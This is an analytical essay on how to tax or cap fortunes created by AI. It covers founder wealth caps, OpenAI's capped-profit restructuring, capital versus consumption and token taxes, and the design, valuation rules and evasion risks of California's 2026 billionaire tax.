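Suppose a founder owns 30% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and the country adopts a cap of $1 billion. She has to give up shares worth $299 billion, which leaves her with 0.1% of the company. *Capping Extreme Wealth*, Njoo's unfinished proposal for a worldwide cap, would give founders five to ten years to do this and forbid them to keep the votes attached to the shares. They could sell the shares, pass them to an employee trust or donate them to charity. Elsewhere, the draft sends wealth above the cap to sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned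 pools of investments.

| Who receives the shares | Who votes them | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers on the stock market, with the state taking the proceeds | Mostly large investment funds | A forced sale lowers the price |
| A sovereign wealth fund | The government or managers it appoints | The state gains power over a leading AI company |
| The company's employees | The staff or their trustees | With 5,000 employees, each gets about $60 million |
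| A charitable foundation | Its trustees | The founder may choose the trustees |

A market sale is the least disruptive option for one founder but gets harder if many have to sell at once. The five largest fortunes in November 2026 came to about $1.95 trillion, and a $1 billion cap would put nearly all of it up for sale. No one subject to the cap could buy a large block, so most of the shares would go to pension funds, index funds and foreign investors. A billionaire from a country without a cap could become the largest individual shareholder in an American AI company.

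A foundation would leave the most room for evasion. Robeyns's limit applies to wealth that people keep for themselves, so a founder could comply by giving everything above the cap to a charitable foundation. If she then ran the foundation, she would still vote 30% of the shares. Robeyns acknowledges that she has not yet clearly distinguished personal wealth from wealth that someone has as part of an organisation. Without that distinction, a cap is of little use for AI companies.

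The founder may also remain chief executive after selling the shares, and she could then still decide how the company trains its models and how they respond to users. The new shareholders could dismiss her much more easily than when she held 30% of the votes, but scattered shareholders rarely dismiss a successful chief executive. To limit her control of the technology, the law would also have to regulate the company's governance.

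A $1 billion cap on a founder's $300 billion fortune would bring in $299 billion once. If her remaining $1 billion grew by 10%, the state would collect $100 million the next year, about 0.03% as much, and she could owe nothing by spending the gain. Giving her ten years to sell would only spread out the same sum. New founders would reach the cap in later years, but many would anticipate it and share ownership earlier, which is partly the purpose of a cap. A yearly 2% tax would raise only $6 billion in its first year but would keep bringing in money for as long as the fortune lasted.

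The state could get a lasting income from the cap by keeping the shares and spending only part of the returns. Paying out 4% of the $299 billion each year would provide about $12 billion, or $35 for each American. If the state spent the full $299 billion in the first year, it would have to find the money elsewhere in the second.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI tried a voluntary cap on investors' returns. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could raise money from investors. According to its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, the first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors would probably get a lower multiple. Everything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore take out at most $1 billion, and if the stake came to be worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

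This limit was much looser than a wealth cap. It applied to each investment, so an investor could take out more by putting in more. It was meant for an extreme case in which one company developed AI that could do most human work and earned more than any company in history.

The cap lasted until OpenAI needed far more money. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), the company wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now required, needed conventional shares. In *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025), Altman also wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong competitors. If competition keeps profits low, though, a cap on very high profits has little effect and so costs investors little.

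OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to its announcement, *Built to Benefit Everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion, or roughly 26% of the company. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Other shareholders' returns are no longer capped.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and employees to at most $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI ended up worth $1.2 trillion, the foundation would have received $200 billion under the caps, while a 26% stake would be worth $312 billion. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, while the stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares brought. The change leaves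 the foundation better off if OpenAI is modestly successful, but it gave up most of the foundation's claim in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

The change did not need a vote in any legislature, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop it. Instead, they negotiated commitments on safety and on the foundation's control of the company, and allowed the cap to be removed.

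## Choosing what to tax

A wealth cap brings in most of its money once, but a government has to pay for a floor every year. Rich countries now raise most of their revenue from wages, and that source shrinks if machines take over the work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of national income, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

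Here α is the capital share and ε measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 49% of national income when the capital share is 35%, 31% when it is 63%, and under 10% when it is 90%, so the government then has to tax something else.

### Normal returns and rents

Whether a tax on capital does damage depends largely on which part of the profit it takes. The normal return is the minimum investors need to invest, and a rent is anything they earn above it. Suppose investors require 8% a year. A data centre that costs $1 billion and earns $80 million a year makes only the normal return, so a 50% tax on its profit would leave $40 million and nobody would build it. An AI model that costs the same but earns $300 million a year would leave its owner $150 million after the tax, so she would still build it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend heavy taxes on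 rents and, in today's economy, none on the normal return.

It is hard to tell rent from the normal return on a risky investment. If ten developers each spend $1 billion and nine fail, the survivor's $800 million a year looks like an enormous rent, but it is only an 8% annual return on the $10 billion the ten spent together. A tax that took most of it would discourage future developers from investing.

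A cash-flow tax avoids this problem in theory. Companies deduct their whole investment at once, cannot deduct interest, and get a refund when they make a loss. At a rate of 50%, the state in effect pays half of every investment and takes half of every profit, so a project that was worthwhile before the tax remains worthwhile. But Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that the leading AI developers were still losing money, so a government that introduced this tax now might start by paying them refunds.

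### Nine possible tax bases

| Tax base | Who pays | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Owners of large fortunes, even if they never sell or spend | Undervaluing private companies, hiding assets, moving abroad |
| Capital income | Owners who receive dividends, interest or gains from sales | Keeping profits inside the company and not selling |
| Inheritances | Heirs, about once a generation | Gifts during life, trusts |
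| Consumption | Everyone who buys things | Unrecorded sales, passing off private spending as business costs |
| Land | Landowners | Attributing the land's value to the buildings on it |
| Company profits | Shareholders, and workers if investment falls | Paying fees to a related company in a low-tax country |
| Computing power | Owners of data centres, and their customers | Building elsewhere, using fewer calculations |
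| Robots | Owners of automated factories and warehouses | Disputing what counts as a robot |
| Tokens | AI companies and their customers | Misreporting counts, running a free model privately |

An investor who earns 5% a year pays as much under a 40% tax on capital income as under a yearly wealth tax of 1.9%. But a 2% wealth tax takes the whole gain of a saver who earns 2% and only a tenth of the gain of an investor who earns 20%. If large investors keep getting better returns than small ones, a capital income tax therefore targets them better in theory. In practice, most countries tax a rise in share prices only when the owner sells, so a founder who keeps her shares can postpone that tax indefinitely, whereas she would owe a wealth tax every year.

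An inheritance tax also applies to founders who never sell their shares, but only when they die, by which time the fortune may have grown for decades. At 7% a year, it reaches 15 times its original size after 40 years.

Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. Growiec and colleagues, who survey these proposals, add that data centres and robot factories will need it. But they cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so even taxing all of it would pay for only a small floor. They see a similar case for taxing energy, which governments can already measure with electricity meters, though more efficient AI would shrink the tax base.

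### Why the best-known answer is zero

The most influential result in the theory of capital taxation is that the best rate is zero. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz derived it in 1976 by imagining a society where nobody owns anything yet and people differ only in how easily they can earn. The government wants to take as much as possible from high earners to help low earners, but if it takes too much, high earners will switch to easier jobs.

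Suppose a surgeon will keep operating as long as taxes cost her no more than $100,000 a year. The government can take all of that from her salary. If it takes $10,000 from her savings instead, it must cut the tax on her salary by $10,000 to keep her at work. The savings tax also makes her spend sooner than she would like, and this change leaves her worse off without raising any money. The government must cut her salary tax further to make up for that, so it has less for low earners.

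Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, calls this the view from the beginning of history. He contrasts it with the view from the end of history, which the economist Stanley Fischer analysed in 1980. Once everyone has finished working and saving, a tax cannot change what they did, so the best policy is to take all capital and share it out. Nobody would save if they expected this, so the government does best by promising not to tax capital and later breaking its promise, but savers can foresee this.

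Real governments set taxes when large fortunes already exist and future saving still matters. The zero result also fails if high earners are keener savers than other people, because their savings then indicate something about their earning power and a positive tax becomes worthwhile. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues estimate the best rate on capital income in that case at 2% on average and 4.5% for high earners. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva also allow for differences in how much people like to save, but they arrive at more than 40%, a gap so wide that the theory can rule out very little.

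AI weakens the zero result further, because Atkinson and Stiglitz compare a tax on savings with a tax on wages. The wage tax is the better option in their comparison, but it raises little money when there are few wages left.

In principle, a government could tax existing fortunes heavily once and promise never to do it again. Japan did this in 1946 and 1947, with a top rate of 90%, and an economic boom followed. But Japan was under Allied occupation after a lost war, and few governments could make the promise believable. In 1999, Donald Trump proposed a one-time levy of 14.25% on the richest Americans to pay off the national debt, but it was never enacted.

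Hemel's most useful point is that investors may not trust a low tax to last. If fortunes keep growing, investors may expect voters to seize them eventually, and so save less now. He calls this the "shadow tax of inequality". An investor who sees a 30% chance of a 50% levy in ten years expects to lose 15% of her wealth, which is equivalent to a wealth tax of about 1.6% a year. A dependable 1% annual tax would be better for her if it removed the threat. But a working wealth tax requires officials and records that would also make a later seizure easier. Hemel suggests that weak tax offices in some poor countries may reassure investors for this reason.

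### Whether a capital tax lowers wages

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a capital tax as long as their work is still needed. He assumes that savers insist on a certain return after tax. If they get less, they spend their money instead of investing it, and capital becomes scarcer until the return before tax rises enough to make up for the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and earn less.

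The table applies this to an economy with an income of 100 and a capital share of 35%. It ignores depreciation and assumes that savers respond fully to a 20% tax on capital income.

| | No tax | 20% tax, elasticity of substitution 1 | 20% tax, elasticity of substitution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 100 | 71 | 52 |
| Wages | 65 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Wages plus revenue | 65 | 63.8 | 63.2 |

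Workers lose from a tax on capital even if the state gives them every dollar it collects. They lose more when machines replace workers easily, because more capital disappears and the tax raises less. This is a problem for Trammell and Patel's proposal of a worldwide tax on capital. They expect capital to accumulate quickly wherever returns are good, and Albrecht points out that capital this responsive would also shrink quickly under a tax. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money to another country, but they could still save less.

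The argument depends on savers responding almost completely. In the example, workers gain if the capital stock shrinks by less than 25% at an elasticity of 1, or by less than 39% at an elasticity of 2. Albrecht calls the full response a benchmark and accepts that it could fail. A full response seems least likely for the largest fortunes, since someone with $300 billion cannot easily spend it rather than save it. The argument also depends on how fast capital shrinks. Owners of office buildings would take decades to run down their capital, but a stock of AI hardware that loses 30% of its value a year could shrink very quickly.

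His model also has no rents. A tax that takes only rents leaves the normal return alone, so investment and wages need not fall.

Under full automation the objection is much weaker, because hardly anyone has wages to lose. Slower growth would still reduce what the state could pay people later, but Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers this a minor concern in a world of abundance. He adds that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and profits, and suggests that they do so partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. That benefit could outweigh the lost investment, though he estimates neither.

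### Why a consumption tax leaves fortunes growing

Korinek and Lockwood's main answer to falling wages is a tax on consumption, such as a value-added tax. A constant rate does not discourage saving. With a 25% tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now, or invest it at 5% and buy $84 worth next year, which is still 5% more. The tax also reaches existing fortunes, because their owners pay it whenever they spend.

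However, most of a very large fortune is never spent. A founder with $300 billion who spends $100 million a year, including tax, would pay $20 million in tax, or less than 0.01% of her wealth. At a 7% return, her fortune would grow by about $21 billion that year. A family that spends its whole income of $50,000 would pay $10,000. Payments funded by a consumption tax can still leave the family better off, but the gap in ownership keeps widening.

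Defenders of a sales tax can reply that it reduces what the fortune will buy, whenever the founder or her heirs spend it. This addresses concerns about luxury spending but does little to address concerns about power, since the tax does not apply to keeping control of a company or giving money to a super PAC.

Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax whose revenue is paid out in equal sums reduces income inequality, but less than a capital tax does, because the consumption tax takes the same proportion from wages as from profits. This finding overstates the consumption tax's effect, since they assume that rich and poor people spend the same share of their income. Higher rates on people who spend more would make the tax fairer but still wouldn't tax reinvested profits.

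Korinek and Lockwood would themselves eventually switch to taxing capital. They imagine a later stage in which AI systems use most of the economy's output to expand, leaving human consumption too small to tax. The problem then resembles managing a fishery, where a bigger catch today means fewer fish later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If that capital grew 15% a year before the tax, it would still grow 11% after it.

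### A simulation of wealth and income taxes

Wossnig compared taxes in a simulated economy of 2,000 households, in which the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50% to about 95%. Households earn different returns on their shares, and those that do well one year tend to do well the next, so wealth gathers at the top. The wealth tax leads some owners to shelter assets or move them abroad, at rates based on studies of real taxes. Wossnig simulated each policy for 600 periods, with at least ten sets of random draws.

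| Policy | Wealth Gini at the end |
|---|---|
| No government | 0.63 |
| Income tax with a universal basic income | 0.58 |
| 1% wealth tax | 0.19 |
| 2% wealth tax | 0.15 |
| 5% wealth tax | 0.17 |

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is not a forecast. With interest at 2% a period, a period is roughly a year, so the table describes an economy after centuries of the same policy. The state also takes shares at book value, without finding buyers or pushing down the price. In the main wealth-tax run, it ends up with a fund worth five to seven times annual output, and households are more equal partly because the state owns so much of the wealth.

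Wossnig warns that the contrast between the two kinds of tax is "partly a property of how this engine is built". In the model, fortunes become more unequal through returns on shares, and a wealth tax removes shares directly. The test also measures only what people own, so a universal basic income could greatly improve life for poor households but barely change this Gini coefficient if they spent the money.

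### Robots, computing power and tokens

A tax on robots appeals to people who think a machine that takes a worker's job should be taxed in the worker's place. Robots are also hard to move abroad. Korinek and Lockwood object that taxing a car factory's robots would discourage the factory from investing, whereas taxing a robot cleaning service that households buy would not, because that is a tax on consumption. They would wait to tax productive robots and chips until the later stage, when AI systems use most of the output.

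Governments could tax computing by counting chips or by using the records cloud companies already keep of how much computing their customers use. But the number of calculations is a poor measure of value. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that if a developer halves the calculations needed to write a web page, the tax halves too. Growiec and colleagues describe a variant in which the state auctions a limited number of permits to build chips and robots. Companies would pay before the machines existed, which makes evasion harder.

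Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens, the fragments of text in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. The tax would be a percentage of the price, like a sales tax. Some American politicians and business people have instead proposed a fixed charge per token, which is much worse because it stays the same as token prices fall. According to the critic Dave Friedman, whom Wossnig cites, the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, tokens that cost $10 now would cost five cents in a year, and a $1 charge on them would rise from 10% of the price to 20 times the price.

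AI companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens without changing the service. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the counts, but concede that nobody can yet do this reliably without access to the model's internals. A business could avoid the tax altogether by running a free model on its own computers.

The exemption for business customers is a bigger limitation. Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in taxing only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax. Its clients might pay value-added tax on its services, as they would have anyway, so the token tax would add little beyond a charge on households' own use of chatbots.

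### Whether hardware or software earns the lasting profit

Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax as the least effective policy they consider, because they expect AI software's share of income to shrink towards zero. Wossnig expects almost the opposite, that the AI rent will be the only surplus that lasts. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what will be scarce.

Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to be scarce because they assume software capacity grows faster. Suppose software earns 20% of national income and hardware 80%, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If software capacity grows tenfold relative to hardware, software's share of income drops to about 2.4%, and the revenue from a 10% tax on software income falls from 2% of national income to 0.24%.

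Wossnig treats hardware as something anyone can build or rent, so competition pushes its return down. The trained model and the brand are scarce. The model's owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value of all cognitive work, or about 13% of national output every year. Wossnig acknowledges that this markup is an assumption. The simulation can show which taxes would reach a lasting AI rent, but not whether one will exist.

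Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which mostly rules out a lasting markup. In Wossnig's analysis, the rent shrinks and can disappear when rival developers and free models compete. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a few companies will keep control of the best AI.

The evidence from 2026 leans towards hardware. AI developers were losing money, Chinese laboratories were giving strong models away, and older Nvidia chips had become more expensive to rent. But Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging low prices for now to gain customers, so this could change. A government could avoid betting on either outcome by taxing shareholdings, because the tax would collect from the owners of the chipmaker or the model developer, whichever turned out to be more valuable.

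### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

A tax on shareholdings works only if the shareholders live where the government can tax them. The United States can tax a Californian founder's shares, dividends and capital gains. Britain cannot, even if the founder's company earns billions from British customers. Britain also has trouble taxing the company's profit. Suppose the British branch takes in £100 million, spends £60 million on staff and computing, and pays its parent £38 million for the right to use the model. Britain can tax only the remaining £2 million as profit.

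An importing country therefore has to tax the sale, or tax the licence fee as it leaves the country. Wossnig simulated these options for a country like Britain, with the AI rent going to a foreign owner.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
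| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

The last column matters because foreign owners can use the rent to buy up the rest of the economy. The figures are extreme, though, because the main model gives those owners no other use for the money. If they take all of it home as goods, they end up owning none of the country's capital, but the country's output is about 30% lower because less is invested there.

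When the AI owner lives in the country, the rent stays there and increases wealth inequality. In Wossnig's model, the wealth Gini is about 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. A 5% wealth tax lowers the domestic-owner figure to about 0.54. The Gini is lower with a foreign owner only because the richest beneficiary lives abroad, so a government that tracked domestic inequality alone could miss the rent lost abroad.

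The two kinds of country also face different risks of avoidance. If the United States taxed its own AI companies on every token, customers could switch to foreign models. A British levy on sales in Britain would apply to American and Chinese companies alike. They could not avoid it by moving their servers, but they could still record the income in another country. In Wossnig's model, a company that is good at this cuts Britain's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, so the levy needs strict rules about where a sale takes place.

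Foreign governments can undermine such a levy more than tax avoidance can. The United States regards digital taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar one. Tax treaties also usually cap taxes on licence fees well below the 30% in the simulation. Irwin and colleagues suggest that importing countries act together, since a market the size of the European Union is harder to retaliate against than a single country. A country unwilling to risk taxing the rent could instead support free AI models, which would lower prices and keep more of the gains at home but raise no money for a floor.

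## Setting the rate and collecting a wealth tax

A tax on shareholdings limits large fortunes only if the rate is high enough and officials can collect the tax. A higher rate makes collection harder because it gives owners more reason to hide their wealth or leave.

### How high the rate would have to be

Suppose a founder's fortune grows 20% a year in an economy that grows 5%. To hold her share of the economy steady, an annual tax has to cut her growth to 5% as well, so the rate t must satisfy:

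(1 + r)(1 − t) = 1 + g

Here r is the fortune's growth before the tax and g is the economy's growth. With r at 20% and g at 5%, t is 12.5%. A 2% tax would leave the fortune growing 17.6% a year, so it would double relative to the economy in about 6.1 years instead of 5.2. A single 5% levy would do even less, because the fortune would regain its old size in under four months.

A flat wealth tax takes the smallest share of returns from the fastest-growing fortunes. A 2% tax takes half of a 4% return but only a tenth of a 20% return.

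| Fortune's growth before tax | Economy's growth | Annual tax that holds the share steady | Part of the year's gain it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | 1.9% | 29% |
| 7% | 2% | 4.7% | 71% |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 41% | 5% | 25.5% | 88% |

The last row is realistic. Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, report that the wealth of California's billionaires grew 41% in 2023, 41% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Growth was slower over a longer period. The 400 or so richest Americans owned wealth equal to 2.4% of the country's yearly output in 1982 and 20% in 2025, so their wealth outgrew the economy by about 5% a year. An extra annual tax of roughly 4.8% would have offset that excess growth if nobody had changed their behaviour.

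A fixed rate also becomes too high or too low when growth changes. If the founder's returns dropped to 3%, a 12.5% tax would shrink her fortune by about 10% a year. A legislature could instead tie the rate to the average growth of the largest fortunes over the previous three years. An owner who beat that average would keep most of the difference, so she would still have a reason to invest well.

No recent wealth tax comes near these rates. Norway's top rate is 1.1%, according to Working with Norwegians' *Norway's Wealth Tax, Explained* (2026), and Sweden charged 1.5% until it abolished its tax in 2007. Evidence about how people respond to a wealth tax therefore comes from rates about a tenth as high as an AI boom might require.

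### Who owes the tax

California's Proposition 40, which voters decided on in November 2026, is a useful example because its drafters tried to close the gaps that had weakened European wealth taxes. *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (Jimenez 2025), the measure's legal text, sets out a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide net worth of California residents with at least $1 billion, counting a married couple as one person. The rate applies to the whole fortune and rises from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Within that range, each extra dollar of wealth adds 50 to 60 cents to the owner's tax, though Galle and colleagues, some of whom helped draft the measure, found only one Californian whose fortune fell there.

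Under the text, anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026 is liable, and the tax depends on what that person owns on December 31, 2026. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly left the state after January 1, so he would still owe the tax, while a billionaire who moved to California in March would not. If a court rejects either date, the text replaces it with the earliest one the law allows.

Opponents say the rule encouraged the departures it was meant to prevent. *PROP 40*, from the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, points out that the residence date fell 77 days after the measure was filed. At least six billionaires announced moves in that time, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026) puts the tax on those six at $27 billion. Galle and colleagues doubt that most of the moves would count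 as changes of residence, because California considers where a person's family, business and daily life are, and few people can move all of that in 11 weeks. The state would have to win that argument in each case against people who can afford very good lawyers.

A past residence date also works only once. Under an annual tax, people could leave before the next year's date, so a government that wants lasting revenue cannot avoid the problem of migration this way.

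By default, California claims the right to tax all of a resident's wealth, wherever it is. A taxpayer can ask for a smaller share to be taxed by proving that the fortune mostly grew elsewhere and had little connection with California over the past four years, but the taxable share normally cannot fall below 25%. The Hoover Institution argues that the US Constitution requires a fairer division among states. Galle and colleagues reply that California already taxes its residents on their worldwide income. No American state had ever enacted such a tax, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, so neither side has a close precedent.

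### Valuing a private AI company

Publicly traded shares, which Forbes estimates make up 72% of California billionaires' wealth, are easy to value. The text uses their market price on the valuation date. For a private company, it adds the company's book value to 7.5 times its average yearly profit over three years, a formula based on Swiss practice. The owner's taxable stake is her percentage of that total.

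This formula works tolerably for a chain of car dealerships but badly for an AI developer. Suppose a developer has a book value of $20 billion, loses money every year, and recently sold shares to investors at a $300 billion valuation. The formula counts the losses as zero and values the company at $20 billion. A founder with a 15% stake would then be taxed on $3 billion and owe $150 million. To prevent this, the text bars valuing a company below the value implied by any sale of its shares within two years of the valuation date. The founder's stake is then valued at $45 billion, and she owes $2.25 billion.

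A company that can live on its revenue could avoid the floor by not selling shares for two years. The formula would then apply again unless the tax office proved that its result was far too low. The floor can also be too high. New investors often receive shares with first claim on the money if the company is sold, so the price they pay can overstate what a founder's ordinary shares are worth.

Norway has no such floor and values private companies at book value alone. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) cites an estimate that this came to about 70% of market value on average in 2021. The gap could be many times larger for a company whose main asset is a trained model.

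### Taxing votes as if they were shares

The most disputed clause concerns founders whose shares carry extra votes. For private companies, it presumes that a person's ownership percentage is at least as large as their voting percentage. A founder with 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes in a $100 billion company has a stake worth about $13 billion. Under the presumption, she is taxed as if it were worth $60 billion and owes $3 billion, or 23% of its actual value.

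Critics claimed that Page and Brin would face something similar at Alphabet, Google's parent. Galle and colleagues call this absurd because the clause does not apply to publicly traded companies and any owner can submit an appraisal instead of using the formula. They are probably right about how the state would treat Alphabet, but the text is less clear than they suggest. It defines a publicly traded asset as one that trades on an exchange or similar market. The founders' high-vote shares do not trade, although the company's other shares do.

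An owner may replace the formula with an appraisal only after showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that the formula would substantially overstate the value of her stake. A founder with 13% of the shares and a recent funding round could probably show this, but the burden of proof is on her. A safer draft would have taxed the economic value of the shares and named the abuse the formula was aimed at, which Galle and colleagues say was tax planning by family businesses that use trusts.

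Keeping the presumption would tax founders for control without ownership, and they could avoid the extra tax by giving up their special votes. That might appeal to someone who worries mainly about founders' power, but a direct limit on such votes would limit that power more openly and with less risk in court.

### Founders with shares but no cash

The California Budget & Policy Center uses Zuckerberg as an example. He would owe about $10 billion on a taxable fortune of $200 billion, which he could pay at once or in five yearly instalments of $2 billion. The state charges 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance, so paying in instalments would cost him another $1.5 billion.

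Galle and colleagues say he could raise the money by selling 5% of his stake, which would reduce his share of Meta from 13.7% to about 13%. This ignores the income tax on the sale. If nearly all of the price were taxable gain, at a combined federal and state rate of about 37%, he would have to sell almost 8% of his stake to have $10 billion left. He could avoid the income tax by borrowing against his shares instead of selling them. Either way, he would bear the risk that the share price falls after December 31. If it halved before he sold, the 5% tax would equal 10% of his stake's new value.

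The founder of a private company may have no market in which to sell her shares. If the tax exceeds the value of all her publicly traded assets, the text lets her defer the excess. She signs a contract with the state to pay 5% of any money or property she later takes out of the company. The contract still binds her if she leaves California, and her estate has to settle the bill when she dies. The state charges no interest, but in effect it becomes a silent owner of a small part of the company, because the tax grows tenfold if the company does and the state gets nothing if the company fails.

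Accepting shares as payment would be simpler, but the text does not offer this option. A founder who owed 2% could hand over 2% of her shares, and nobody would need to value them exactly once it was clear she was above the threshold. This would suit an annual tax on AI companies, whose value is hard to judge and can change in weeks. It would also directly reduce the founder's control. After ten years of paying in shares, a 30% stake would fall to 24.5% at a 2% rate and to 7.9% at a 12.5% rate. As with shares surrendered under a wealth cap, the state would have to decide who should hold and vote the shares.

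### Trusts, gifts and audits

A billionaire could try to get below the threshold by giving assets away before the valuation date. The text therefore counts gifts of more than $1 million made after October 15, 2025 as still belonging to the giver. It also does not subtract debts owed to relatives or to the taxpayer's own companies, or charitable pledges made after the same date. If a living billionaire has put property into a trust, the state taxes either the billionaire or the trust on it, even if the trust is in another state. Without this rule, a founder with $5 billion could place $4.1 billion in trusts for her children and owe nothing.

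The tax has narrow exemptions for pensions, for up to $5 million of art, vehicles and similar property, and for real estate the owner holds directly, which California already taxes under separate constitutional limits. The real estate exemption is the largest gap, since a billionaire could buy land with money that would otherwise be taxable. However, the tax office may disregard deals made mainly to avoid the tax.

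California's tax office must examine every return and has ten years to demand more money. It can borrow up to $50 million to get started, which is about $235,000 for each of the 213 Californians on the Forbes list. Suppose a founder owes $500 million but reports $300 million. If the office finds out, she pays the missing $200 million plus a 40% penalty of $80 million. Leaving aside interest and prosecution, she can expect to gain by underreporting unless she thinks the chance of discovery is above 71%. For listed shares, discovery is close to certain. For a private company, she can usually find an appraiser who believes a low figure is right, so the text also lets the office fine the appraiser.

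### What California could expect to collect

| Estimate | One-time revenue | Later loss of income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Galle and colleagues | $100 billion | Very small |
| California's Legislative Analyst's Office | "Tens of billions" | Probably under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | $40 billion | At least $65 billion in today's money |

Galle and colleagues start from $2.18 trillion of billionaire wealth, take 5%, and subtract a tenth of that for avoidance. If the six announced departures were all valid, the same method would give about $74 billion. The Hoover Institution assumes many more people have left or will leave, and counts as a loss the income tax they would have paid in every future year. It therefore expects the state to end up at least $25 billion worse off. The last row of the table shows the figure this estimate implies.

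That loss looks too high. If the discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate of revenue, losing $65 billion in today's money means losing about $2 billion a year forever. Galle and colleagues estimate that the state's billionaires together pay only about $3 billion a year in state income tax, since many of them rarely sell shares. A one-time tax would therefore have to permanently eliminate two-thirds of that revenue. The Hoover Institution argues more convincingly that founders might start new companies elsewhere if they expect the tax to return, but nobody has measured that effect.

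### Hidden wealth, moved wealth and moved people

When a government raises a wealth tax, the wealth that people declare usually falls. The right response depends on where the missing wealth went.

| What the owner does | Example | What would counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Hides wealth | Leaves an investment account off the tax return | Automatic reports from banks and companies |
| Moves wealth | Shifts savings into an exempt business | Fewer exemptions |
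| Moves away | Settles in a country without the tax | Exit taxes, or agreements between countries |

Hiding wealth seems to matter most in Switzerland, where people report their own financial wealth and banks send the tax office no information. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared Swiss cantons that changed their rates by different amounts between 2003 and 2015. It found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised declared wealth by about 43% over five to six years.

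Brülhart and colleagues studied tax records from Lucerne, which halved its wealth tax rate in 2009, and Bern, which made only a small cut, to see where the extra wealth came from. About 49% of Lucerne's extra wealth was financial assets that existing residents had not declared before. Another 24% came with people who moved in, 21% was higher house prices, and at most 6% was new saving. They cannot observe hidden accounts, but they think evasion is the most likely explanation for the largest share, because residents could hardly have saved so much so quickly.

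Responses are smaller in the other countries reviewed. Studies of tax changes in the Netherlands, Denmark and Catalonia estimate that each percentage point of tax reduces declared wealth by 14% to 32%. This suggests that automatic reporting greatly limits the response, though the studies cover different taxpayers and periods.

These numbers count against very high rates. If each extra point always had the Swiss effect, the rate that raised the most money would be about 2.8%. With the 25% response estimated for the richest 1% of Danes, it would be about 4.5%. A rate of 12.5% would then collect much less than a rate of 3%. These figures are not reliable predictions, because they extrapolate far beyond the low rates that were studied, and because listed shares are much harder to hide than a Swiss savings account. They still imply that a government would have to build a reporting system before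 it raised the rate.

The Swiss findings also cast doubt on the simulation in which a wealth tax sharply reduced inequality. Wossnig assumes that a 5% tax leads owners to shelter less than 4% of the taxed wealth, not counting what they send abroad. The Swiss response to a change of one percentage point in the tax rate was several times larger.

Sweden's old wealth tax exempted stakes of more than a quarter in a private business. Owners therefore had good reason to keep personal savings inside the company, where they could lower their tax without hiding any wealth. Tax officials responded by treating a company's cash as personal wealth if it exceeded twice its short-term debts. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) puts the average wealth tax at the top of the Swedish distribution at about 0.5%, a third of the official rate.

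### How many rich people leave

Jakobsen and colleagues also provide the best evidence on migration. After Sweden unexpectedly repealed its wealth tax, the rate at which wealthy people left the country fell by 30%, though from a very low level. The researchers estimate that one extra percentage point of tax eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%, and they found similar responses to earlier reforms in Denmark.

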